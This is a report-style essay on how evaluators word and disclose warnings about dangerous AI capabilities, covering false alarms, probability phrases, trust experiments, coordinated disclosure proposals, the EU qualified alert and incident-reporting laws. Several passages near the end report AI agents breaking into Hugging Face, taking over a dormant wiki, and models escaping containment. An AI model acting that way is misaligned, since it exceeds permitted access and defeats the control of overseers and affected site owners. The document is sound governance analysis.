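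Another remedy is to stop counting near misses as plain false alarms. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) argue that the official measures misrepresent both the number of false alarms and the skill of forecasters. They also question the usual belief that false alarms make people less willing to respond. The public might welcome a finer distinction, since many of Trainor and colleagues' interviewees brought up, unprompted, whether the forecaster was to blame. But "near miss" needs a definition. Many people would apply it to a tornado that narrowly avoids a town that had a warning, whereas Mackie uses it for a dangerous event that came without a warning and happened to do no harm.

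Suppose an evaluator warns that a new AI model can probably break into a well-defended network on its own, and a later test shows that the model completes every step except the last. The warning was wrong about the capability, but a developer would make a worse mistake by treating it as baseless.

### How far this applies to AI

None of these studies tested warnings about AI, so applying them to AI evaluators takes some guesswork. Tornado warnings go to everyone in an area, while many AI warnings go to a few specialists at developers, government institutes and security agencies. Specialists can ask to see the evidence and can understand a technical explanation of what went wrong, so they should be more forgiving of false alarms.

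False alarms can affect experts too. Nautilus reports that repeated false alarms in intensive care units can lead to "alarm fatigue" among nurses, who then respond less well to real ones. Staff at an AI company who sort through automatic alerts from monitoring software could develop the same problem. But a minister who hears from an AI evaluator three times a year is unlikely to.

But when warnings are rare, each one matters more. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and people there still had little idea how many had been false. Officials who receive AI warnings will have even fewer cases to judge by, so one memorable mistake could dominate their opinion of an evaluator. If early false alarms do as lasting damage as they did in the British experiment, a few accurate warnings may not repair it.

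Commercial interests are a bigger difference. A developer that would have to delay a release benefits from believing that a warning is false, while a householder gains nothing from disbelieving a tornado warning. People in the experiments discounted warnings because of what experience had taught them about the warnings' accuracy. A developer could cite an old false alarm as an excuse even if its own staff believed the new warning. Better explanations and probabilities would do little to prevent that. It would help more if the developer had agreed in advance what it would do after a given finding.

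People can also distrust warnings without any false alarms, as did those who suspected that Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos was advertising. Trainor and colleagues found that interviewees who trusted their local forecasters less thought false alarms were more common, while the actual false alarm ratio made no significant difference to this perception after accounting for other factors. If people suspect an AI evaluator of seeking attention, they might therefore believe it has issued false alarms when it hasn't.

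### Warnings that nobody can check

People usually find out fairly soon whether a tornado came, but they may never find out whether an AI warning was right. The developer may add safeguards that prevent the harm. An attack may go unnoticed, or investigators may be unable to tell whether the attacker used a model. It may even remain unclear whether the model has the capability if later tests fail to elicit it.

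A year without an attack is weak evidence that a warning was wrong, but many people would still remember the warning as a false alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 25%. If the model is dangerous, the chance that someone will use it for a visible attack within a year is 10% without extra safeguards and 1% with them. If it is harmless, the chance is zero. After a year without an attack, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 25% to 23% if the developer did nothing, and to 24.8% if it added the safeguards.

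Mackie compares a sound warning to buying fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down. The comparison is fair for a single warning, but insurers can justify their prices with records of how many houses burn each year, and AI evaluators have no such record. If an evaluator explains every year without an incident by saying that the safeguards must have worked, nobody can prove it wrong, and recipients have good reason to become suspicious. The evaluator needs some positive evidence, such as logs of serious attempts that the safeguards blocked.

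The capability is usually easier to check than the harm. Other evaluators can repeat the test on a version of the model without safeguards, and try again a year later with better elicitation. OpenAI quickly settled its August warning about GPT-6 Astra by running further tests. Such checks are more convincing if the original warning states which results would count against it and when the evaluator will report back. Evaluators can also record some warnings as unresolved, so that they don't become false alarms by default.

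Even a careful record of an evaluator's warnings will take years to show whether its probabilities are accurate. If an evaluator gives each warning a 25% chance of being right, and that figure is accurate, there is a 42% chance that the first three warnings will all be false alarms and a 10% chance that the first eight will be.

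## How should an uncertain finding be worded?

A warning is clearest when it gives the probability of danger as a number and describes the strength of the evidence for that number in a separate sentence. The developers and institutes that announced dangerous findings in 2025 and 2026 mostly used phrases such as "cannot rule out", which leave readers to guess at both.

### Probability and quality of evidence

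Suppose two evaluators each put the chance that a model is dangerous at 25%. One has run ten different tests with mixed results, and the other has run a single test on a model it barely knows. One more test could change the second evaluator's estimate much more than the first's. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) calls doubt about a claim itself "direct" uncertainty and doubt about the evidence behind it "indirect". People can usually express direct uncertainty as a number or a range, but they tend to express indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats or a grade such as "low quality".

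Under the cost–loss rule, the decision to warn today depends on the probability, even if the evidence for it is weak. The quality of the evidence matters more for deciding whether to run another test and how soon to look again. A reader who sees "25%, weak evidence" and lowers the figure to 10% has probably counted the weakness twice, because the evaluator should already have allowed for it in the 25%.

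The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, expresses likelihood in seven standard phrases and uses a separate scale, from very low to very high, for its confidence in a finding. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) explain in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* that this confidence depends partly on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree.

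American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which also has seven bands of probability. To avoid confusion, it forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Someone who skims "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember only "high" and "attack". *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that intelligence organisations adopted rules on communicating probability after the failure that led to the 2003 Iraq war, and that virtually all of them chose standard phrases.

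| IPCC phrase | IPCC meaning | Directive 203 phrase | Directive 203 meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | over 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | over 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | over 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
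| Exceptionally unlikely | under 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Climate scientists and American intelligence analysts use different scales for putting probabilities into words, so an 85% chance is "likely" on the first and "very likely" on the second. A 25% chance is "unlikely" on both scales, which is a more awkward problem for AI evaluators. In the biology example, an evaluator using either scale would tell the developer that the flagged model was "unlikely" to be dangerous, in a message meant to make the developer act.

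The choice of phrase also affects which outcome readers think about. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, review research showing that "unlikely" makes people think of the event not happening, while "a small probability" makes them think of it happening, even when they attach similar numbers to both. For an evaluator, "a one in four chance" seems safer than either phrase.

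### What readers make of "likely"

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought the writers meant, then gave the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the IPCC's table of what its probability phrases mean at any time. A third saw the official numerical range beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

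The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities over 90%, but a quarter of volunteers in one study took it to mean less than 70%. Giving them the IPCC's table of definitions helped only a little. Printing numbers in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of best estimates that fell outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Readers who saw narrower ranges than the official ones thought "very likely" covered a span of 11 percentage points, compared with 23 for those who saw the official ranges.

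These volunteers came from one American university community, and most were students, but the pattern has held elsewhere. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Adding numbers beside the words again helped, but Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only 40% of people shown the numbers gave percentages that matched the official meanings. Budescu told them that people's own opinions about the climate may have influenced their answers. Opinions about AI could similarly influence how people read warnings about it.

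Specialists interpret probability phrases reasonably well in some studies and badly in others. In Dhami and Mandel's review, security practitioners shifted their interpretations towards the middle of the scale, just as the public did, and for some physicians "possible" covered a range of 63 percentage points. An evaluator can't fix this by choosing a stronger word, because a word's meaning also depends on the subject. Juanchich (2024) notes that people take "likely" to mean a higher probability when the event is more severe, such as deafness rather than a cold.

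Most people who give out probabilities prefer words, while most people who receive them prefer numbers, at least when the decision is important. Dhami and Mandel suggest that words can help senders keep their credibility after a wrong prediction. An evaluator who says that a model is "possibly" dangerous can never be shown to have been wrong, so nobody can use that warning to check the evaluator's record. A better reason for using words is that "25%" sounds more precise than the evidence allows, but a numerical range solves that problem.

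A warning has to define the capability before it gives the odds, because a number doesn't help if readers disagree about what it refers to. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents, which two people can agree is "very unlikely" while having different events in mind. "Dangerous" is ambiguous in the same way, as is "many" in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

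### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Evaluators may worry that a warning that expresses doubt will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this worry in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

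| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with "could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly reduce either kind of trust, whereas the vague sentence reduced both. Across the first four experiments combined, the range did slightly reduce trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations compared with 0.55 for the vague sentence, but it did not significantly affect trust in the source. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website answered questions about the unemployment rate. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

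Adding the word "estimated" to a number did not make people see it as more uncertain, so the word is a poor substitute for a range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of the uncertainty hardly changed. Evaluators may therefore need to state in words whether a range is wide enough to affect what readers should do.

Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The figure they used was the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care (17%, with a range of 10% to 34%). Again, the vague sentence reduced trust in the source but the range did not. A second study with 2,309 people found that a range also did little harm to trust when the figures were forecasts, which are closer to what a warning contains.

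Statements about the quality of the evidence are more likely to reduce readers' trust. In Schneider and colleagues' three experiments, with 6,489 people in total, readers saw an estimate of how many people with COVID-19 would die. Some also read that the evidence behind it was of high, low or uncertain quality. "Low" and "uncertain" both made people trust the estimate less and use it less in their decisions, while "high" did no better than saying nothing about quality. Adding a reason, such as disagreement between experts, made no difference. It is sensible to rely less on weak evidence, but an evaluator that writes "low quality" next to a 25% chance of disaster should expect some readers to dismiss the estimate. The evaluator can tell them that the 25% already takes the weakness into account, though whether that would help is untested.

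Recent reviews suggest that communicating uncertainty has almost no overall effect on trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies individually found none. The effect may depend on the kind of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge made communicators slightly more credible, while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) say they know of no research on what happens when the same source admits uncertainty repeatedly, as AI evaluators will have to do.

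Expressing uncertainty seems to limit the loss of trust when the evidence changes. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) had 328 people in the United Kingdom imagine an official announcing a new vaccine. The official either said it was 60% effective, without expressing any doubt, or said it was between 50% and 70% effective and explained that the data did not allow a better estimate. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. When they learned that the true figure was nearer 40%, trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further in the group that had heard the confident version.

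The same people can also hear too much doubt. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), a study of messages from the US public health agency, found that framing based on uncertainty raised doubts about vaccines and lowered people's intention to get vaccinated. An evaluator should therefore state its doubt without exaggerating it.

Whether people decide well matters more than whether they trust the warning. The students who played LeClerc and Joslyn's salting game, described earlier, made better decisions when they saw the probability of frost as well as the advice. Schneider and colleagues also cite work by Joslyn and LeClerc in which stating the uncertainty increased trust. Stating uncertainty may work better in weather forecasts than in other warnings, because people have a lifetime of practice with forecasts.

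### What the AI institutes advise

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers how to choose and run automated tests but not how to interpret the results. The closest thing to advice on reporting is ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post on the website of Canada's industry department. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote the post, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), so it carries less weight than a text that all the members agreed on.

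The Canadian institute wants evaluators to be as open as they safely can. At a minimum, they should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold hazardous test material and techniques for getting past safeguards. They should also keep some test questions private, because developers might train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. Where an evaluator can't publish a data set, it can describe how it built and checked the data, perhaps with harmless made-up examples.

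How much to share depends on the reader. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need every detail of a vulnerability to fix it. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't fully check the most serious warnings. Having a second institute repeat the test would reassure them more than a description of the data.

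The post recommends a confidence interval for almost every result. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 89%. That is roughly the range in which its score on a fresh set of similar questions would probably fall if there were enough of them to remove the luck of the draw. The figures match a standard formula, the Wilson interval, in which p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

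**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

With p = 0.83 and n = 100, this gives 0.818 ± 0.073. A second model that got 87 right would have an interval of 79% to 92%. The gap between them is 4 points, give or take about 10, so there is no good reason to call the second model better. (Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real, so evaluators should calculate the margin on the gap itself.)

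An interval accounts only for chance in which questions were asked. GPT-6 Astra's score on the 322 virology questions has an interval of roughly 50% to 61%, far above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, so chance of that kind can't explain the result. The serious doubt is whether success on written questions carries over to laboratory work, which the interval doesn't measure. If many of the questions resembled each other, a correctly calculated interval would also be wider, for the reason Kaur gives about prompts written from templates.

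### Three phrases that mislead

None of the experiments tested the phrases that AI evaluators like to use, so how readers take them is partly guesswork.

"We cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" means only that the probability of danger is above zero, or above some level the writer hasn't stated. It is equally true at 1% and at 90%. Developers often use it more narrowly to mean that they lack the evidence their own policy requires to treat a model as safe, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Outsiders can't know that, so some will suspect that the company knows more than it admits, and others will think it is being legally cautious. The phrase is falsely reassuring when the writer thinks the danger is probable. If OpenAI's staff already believed in August that Astra would turn out to be Critical, "could not rule out" was too weak, and a probability estimate would have been fairer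 to the security specialists they were addressing.

An evaluator can truthfully report "no evidence of" a capability after a thorough search, a weak one or none at all, but readers can easily take the phrase to mean that the capability is absent. If a model fails all 30 attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who could try a hundred times would almost certainly succeed. With only a few more words, the evaluator could write, "It failed all 30 attempts, so its success rate is probably below 10%."

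In the closest experiment, reported in *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues told 800 people that a fictitious health authority had found "no link" between a new vaccine and inflammation of the heart, and later that new evidence contradicted this. Some people had first heard the finding stated without any doubt, while others had heard that it was uncertain, for instance because few people had received the vaccine so far (Undark, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, 2024). Those who had heard about the uncertainty lost less trust. A false "all clear" can also land officials in court, as happened to those who reassured the people of L'Aquila before the 2009 earthquake.

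"The model does not meet the threshold" compares a score with a threshold, but people may take it as a verdict on the model. If a model gets 28 of 100 questions right and the threshold is 31%, the confidence interval runs from 20% to 37%, so its real ability could easily be above the threshold. The phrase also doesn't specify which threshold the writer means. OpenAI treated Astra as High but not Critical in biology, so "Astra does not meet the biology threshold" would have been defensible as a statement about the Critical threshold, but badly misleading. Evaluators who use the phrase should name the threshold, say how far the score is from it, and estimate how much of the gap better elicitation might close.

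### A warning written two ways

In the biology example, one positive test raised the estimated chance that a model was dangerous from 2% to about 25%, enough for a private notice to the developer and a government institute. Here is how an evaluator might word that notice, with a vague version beside it. The model and all the numbers are invented.

| | Clear version | Poor version |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | On 1 March 2027, Model X passed our written test of laboratory skills in virology. We tested a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. We have not tested whether it helps novices in a real laboratory. | Model X showed concerning performance in our biology evaluations. |
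| **Probability** | We see about a 25% chance that this version could enable a novice to make a dangerous virus. Before the test, we put the chance at 2%. If we had started at 1% or 4%, we would now be at 14% or 40%. | We cannot rule out meaningful uplift to malicious actors. |
| **Quality of evidence** | Low. This is a single written test. We estimate that it flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. The 25% already allows for those errors. | Results are preliminary and subject to uncertainty. |
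| **What would change our judgement** | By 5 April we will watch novices do harmless laboratory work with the model's help. If they do well, our estimate will rise to about 84%. If they don't, it will fall to about 6% and we will withdraw this notice. | There is no evidence that anyone has misused the model. |
| **What to do** | Developer: keep this version inside the company, and block detailed virology troubleshooting for users you have not vetted. Government institute: repeat our test with your own questions. | We advise appropriate caution. |
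| **Next review** | 12 April 2027 | We will continue to monitor the situation. |

Every sentence in the poor version could be true, but a developer could accept them all and still ignore the warning. Even a developer that wanted to act would not know where to start. The sentence about misuse is the worst, because the evaluator tested an ability and never looked for misuse. A hurried reader may take that sentence as good news and disregard the warning.

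The clear version states that it is probably a false alarm. This should make a withdrawal in April much less embarrassing, if Batteux and colleagues' result carries over. It also shows a developer who thinks 2% was too high a starting point that even 1% would justify the notice.

The notice's weakness is that its numbers look firmer than a real evaluator's would be. The 5% would usually be an expert's guess, and the evaluator should say so in the notice. The forecasts of 84% and 6% assume that the laboratory study is as good as the written test and fully independent of it. The Canadian institute would also want the notice to disclose who paid for the work and the evaluator's relationship with the developer. The notice leaves out the test questions and the model's best answers so that a leaked copy would not help anyone make a virus. The evaluator can send these to the developer separately.

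## Who should be told, and in what order?

An evaluator that finds a dangerous capability should usually tell the developer and a government body at the same time, then the people who can protect likely targets, and the public last. The developer can restrict the model, and the government body can check that the developer has done so. This order works less well when anyone can already download the model or when the developer disputes the finding.

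A warning can go public too early or reach too few people. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) describes a hypothetical researcher who posts details of a model's hacking ability online before anyone has prepared for it, and a hypothetical company that tells no one because it fears leaking trade secrets or getting into trouble with regulators. Even a warning without instructions can help attackers, because someone who knows that a model can do something has a reason to keep trying. But if only the developer knows, it can release the model anyway, and if only one agency knows, it can ignore the report.

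### Finders, coordinators and defenders

The most detailed proposal borrows from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and publish later. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts this practice to AI abilities that could do serious harm but might also help with defence. A "finder", who may be a company employee, a government tester or an independent researcher, reports the ability to a "coordinator" in the US government. The coordinator judges how urgent each report is and passes the important ones to "defenders", who investigate further and act. The developer might restrict access to the model, a cloud company might tighten its security, and an agency might fix weaknesses in the systems it protects. Defenders should get as much time as possible before the public is told.

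O'Brien and colleagues found that nobody in government was clearly responsible for the newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act on their own. They therefore want a lead agency for each kind of risk, chosen before any report arrives. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest that the Department of Energy lead on nuclear weapons, and would send threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people to the President and the National Security Council. They put the coordinator's budget at $8 million a year, with 15 staff handling 100 to 1,000 reports. That works out to $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is cheap if even one report prevents a serious attack.

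The scheme depends on people agreeing about what to report, and many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought the existing definitions were too vague. Companies may overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything if they fear being penalized for not reporting, or may send nothing if they doubt that the law protects their reports.

It also depended on a 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and it did. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), neither the bureau nor CAISI, the US government's own AI evaluator, now has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents. As a fallback, Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed an independent coordinator,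 perhaps at a research organisation such as MITRE. It could start without a new reporting law, but nobody would be required to report to it.

### Three variations

Apollo Research would start the reporting earlier. Its *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) summarises a plan, first set out in a paper on "zoning", to track the smaller skills that a model needs before it can do something catastrophic. The plan sorts these skills into zones by how close they are to a "red line". Developers would tell a government institute as soon as they saw such a skill, before releasing the model. The institute would guard the information more tightly the closer the skill was to the red line, classifying it if necessary. Institutes would also alert each other if the recipient could keep the information secure.

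This could give defenders months of extra notice, but it gives none if the dangerous ability arrives together with its precursors, as Barnett and Thiergart feared. Most early reports would also require no action, which is tolerable in private notices but not in public ones.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel point out that a flaw in one company's model is often present in others, yet researchers who find one may tell a single developer or nobody. They propose a standard report that covers the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw and how often it appears. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to everyone affected, including data suppliers, other developers, websites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would hear after a delay set by the center. This process suits jailbreaks better than capabilities.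 Developers can try to block a jailbreak, but a model's skill in virology is not a bug and may be what its honest users pay for.

Mehta's proposal deals with what happens after the report. Its first layer applies the finder, coordinator and defender roles to models that companies use internally, often before the public knows that they exist. A coordinator who hears from every company could notice, for instance, that one jailbreak works at two of them. The second layer ties safety measures to numbers, much as banking rules make banks with riskier loans hold more capital. One of these numbers estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

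**exposure = C × A × R**

C is the computing power used in training. A measures how independently the model can act, and R measures how many users and systems it reaches, both on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the most advanced models. A second number counts hours of testing, weighted by the tester's independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts in full, while an hour with only the public interface counts as 0.2. High exposure or few weighted hours of testing would lead to tighter controls, such as isolating the model from networks or slowing its deployment.

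The advantage is that a company could not just file the report and carry on. But Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, and companies would have a strong incentive to choose favourable values for A and R. The formula also gives a score near zero to a very capable model that few systems can reach, even though a single stolen password may be enough to let it reach many. Mehta sets a minimum value for R to prevent this. He concedes that such numbers could make the system look more rigorous than it is.

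Mehta also warns that a government coordinator that receives every company's secrets could use them for surveillance, press companies to build in back doors, or punish those that fall out of political favour. He would have the law limit what the office may do with reports, keep model weights and user data out of them, and make the arrangement expire unless the legislature renews it. A simpler precaution for an evaluator is to tell more than one body, ideally in more than one country.

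### What people already do

No country seems to have adopted any of these schemes in full, but parts of them exist. The UK comes closest to the division of labour that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. When GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest hacking test, AISI acted as the finder, and the National Cyber Security Centre turned the result into advice for defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, although the company itself chose who took part.

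Developers also follow the older practice of reporting flaws in ordinary software privately. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws it finds in other companies' and developers' products. OpenAI prefers to report these through private channels, such as the maker's security contact or a national response team, and by default avoids public bug trackers. It reserves the right to follow a different procedure.

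### The EU's qualified alert

The European Union has gone furthest in writing a route into law. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The text is in the European Commission's *Article 90*. The panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" either of two things:

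- a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level"
- a model meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for its developer.

The standard of evidence is low, because "reason to suspect" is far short of proof and the article names no probability. The 25% chance in the biology example would presumably be enough. The words "concrete identifiable" set a stricter requirement, because the panel has to say what the danger is. A general worry that humans may lose control of AI would probably not qualify. The second ground matters mainly for models that have not been classified. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the law already presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

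An alert needs votes from a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The panel must give its reasons and include a contact at the developer, the relevant facts, and anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the detailed rules, adds that the AI Office must provide a secure interface through which the panel can send, correct, withdraw and close alerts.

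After an alert, the Commission may demand documents and information from the developer, evaluate the model and request measures. It must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These powers are optional under the law, so the panel can't oblige the Commission to act.

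The panel also has a weaker option, which needs the support of only a third of its experts (20 of 60). It can ask the AI Office to send a developer a formal request for information, but the Office can refuse.

In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts from the panel for a year, until its own full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 experts until 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for ten of those twelve months there was no panel to send an alert.

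Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand access to models without waiting for an alert, although *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at only 36 people. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). An alert is therefore no longer the only way to start an inquiry, and its main use now is probably to put a reasoned suspicion on record so that the AI Office can't later claim it didn't know.

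The panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that since October the experts had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, such as how often models had broken out of containment and whether the EU was affected. At the meeting they were still deciding where to start on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The account mentions no qualified alert, and none appears to have become public by early December 2026. The panel could have sent one privately through the secure interface, but more likely nobody has tried the procedure yet.

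Only the panel can issue an alert, but an outside evaluator could send its finding to the panel's members or to the AI Office, and the panel could include that finding among the facts it has gathered. The panel is therefore a useful second recipient when a developer has ignored a finding.

### Reporting laws bind developers

Incident-reporting laws require developers to report on themselves. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California has required them under SB 53 since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

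| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. These laws don't require an outside evaluator such as Apollo or SecureBio to tell anyone if it discovers something alarming, although SB 53 gives members of the public a way to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

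The duties in the table also apply only after an incident. A model that scores far above experts on a virology test has not caused one, so the duties would not cover the private notice in the biology example. California covers part of this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted a separate system for capabilities because an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong.

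Even for events, the scope of the EU's reporting duty is unclear. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the duty. OpenAI reported the break-in, but not an episode in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 of the agents' posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki episode is not clearly either.

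The Commission has tried to make companies less afraid to report incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. But companies still decide whether an incident is serious enough to report, and the wiki episode shows that a lot can stay hidden until an outsider looks.

### How long to wait before publishing

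The standard way to deal with software makers who stall on fixing a flaw is to set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before it publishes the details. The CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45. The maker can use the time to write a fix, but can't prevent publication by doing nothing.

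Whether this suits AI capabilities depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. Suppose that publishing a finding on the first day would lead to 40 units of extra harm, because attackers would learn of the ability while everybody was still exposed. This harm shrinks in proportion as defenders protect themselves. Each day of silence costs 0.2 units, because some attackers already know and people outside the circle can't prepare. If the exposed share halves every h days, the total harm from publishing on day d is:

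**40 × 2^(−d/h) + 0.2d**

The numbers are again invented.

| Day of publication | Exposure halves every 30 days | Exposure halves every 90 days | Defenders make no progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 26 | 37.7 | 46 |
| 60 | 22 | 37.2 | 52 |
| 90 | 23 | 38 | 58 |
| 120 | 26.5 | 39.9 | 64 |

If defenders act quickly, waiting about two months before publishing cuts the harm nearly in half, and it hardly matters whether the deadline is 60 days or 90. If they act slowly, waiting reduces the harm very little. If they do nothing, every day of waiting adds to the harm, so the choice is between publishing at once and keeping the finding secret permanently.

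This suggests that a developer should get more time only if it can show measurable progress. Longpre and Appel would leave decisions about extensions to their coordination centre. The deadline should be public before testing starts, so that nobody can mistake it for an improvised threat.

AI capabilities differ from software flaws in two ways that affect the deadline. First, a flaw usually has a fix, after which the details do much less harm, while a dangerous capability may have only partial remedies, such as filters and checks on users. Second, a capability can't be kept secret for long, because other models soon acquire it. If the NCSC is right that downloadable models will catch up with Astra at hacking during 2027, this would have been true of Astra's hacking ability.

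Evaluators can also publish in stages. They can announce that a model is dangerous at the deadline, or earlier if people need to act, and share the method only with those who need it to build defences. In its August notice about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told security specialists to prepare without explaining how to attack a browser.

### A model that nobody can recall

Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't add safeguards to the copies on other people's computers, and anyone with a copy can strip out the safeguards that came with it. A warning is therefore most valuable before the release. A 90-day deadline would be useless if the release is next week, so an evaluator that finds a dangerous capability in such a model should tell the developer and a government institute within days, and ask the developer to hold the release until both have answered.

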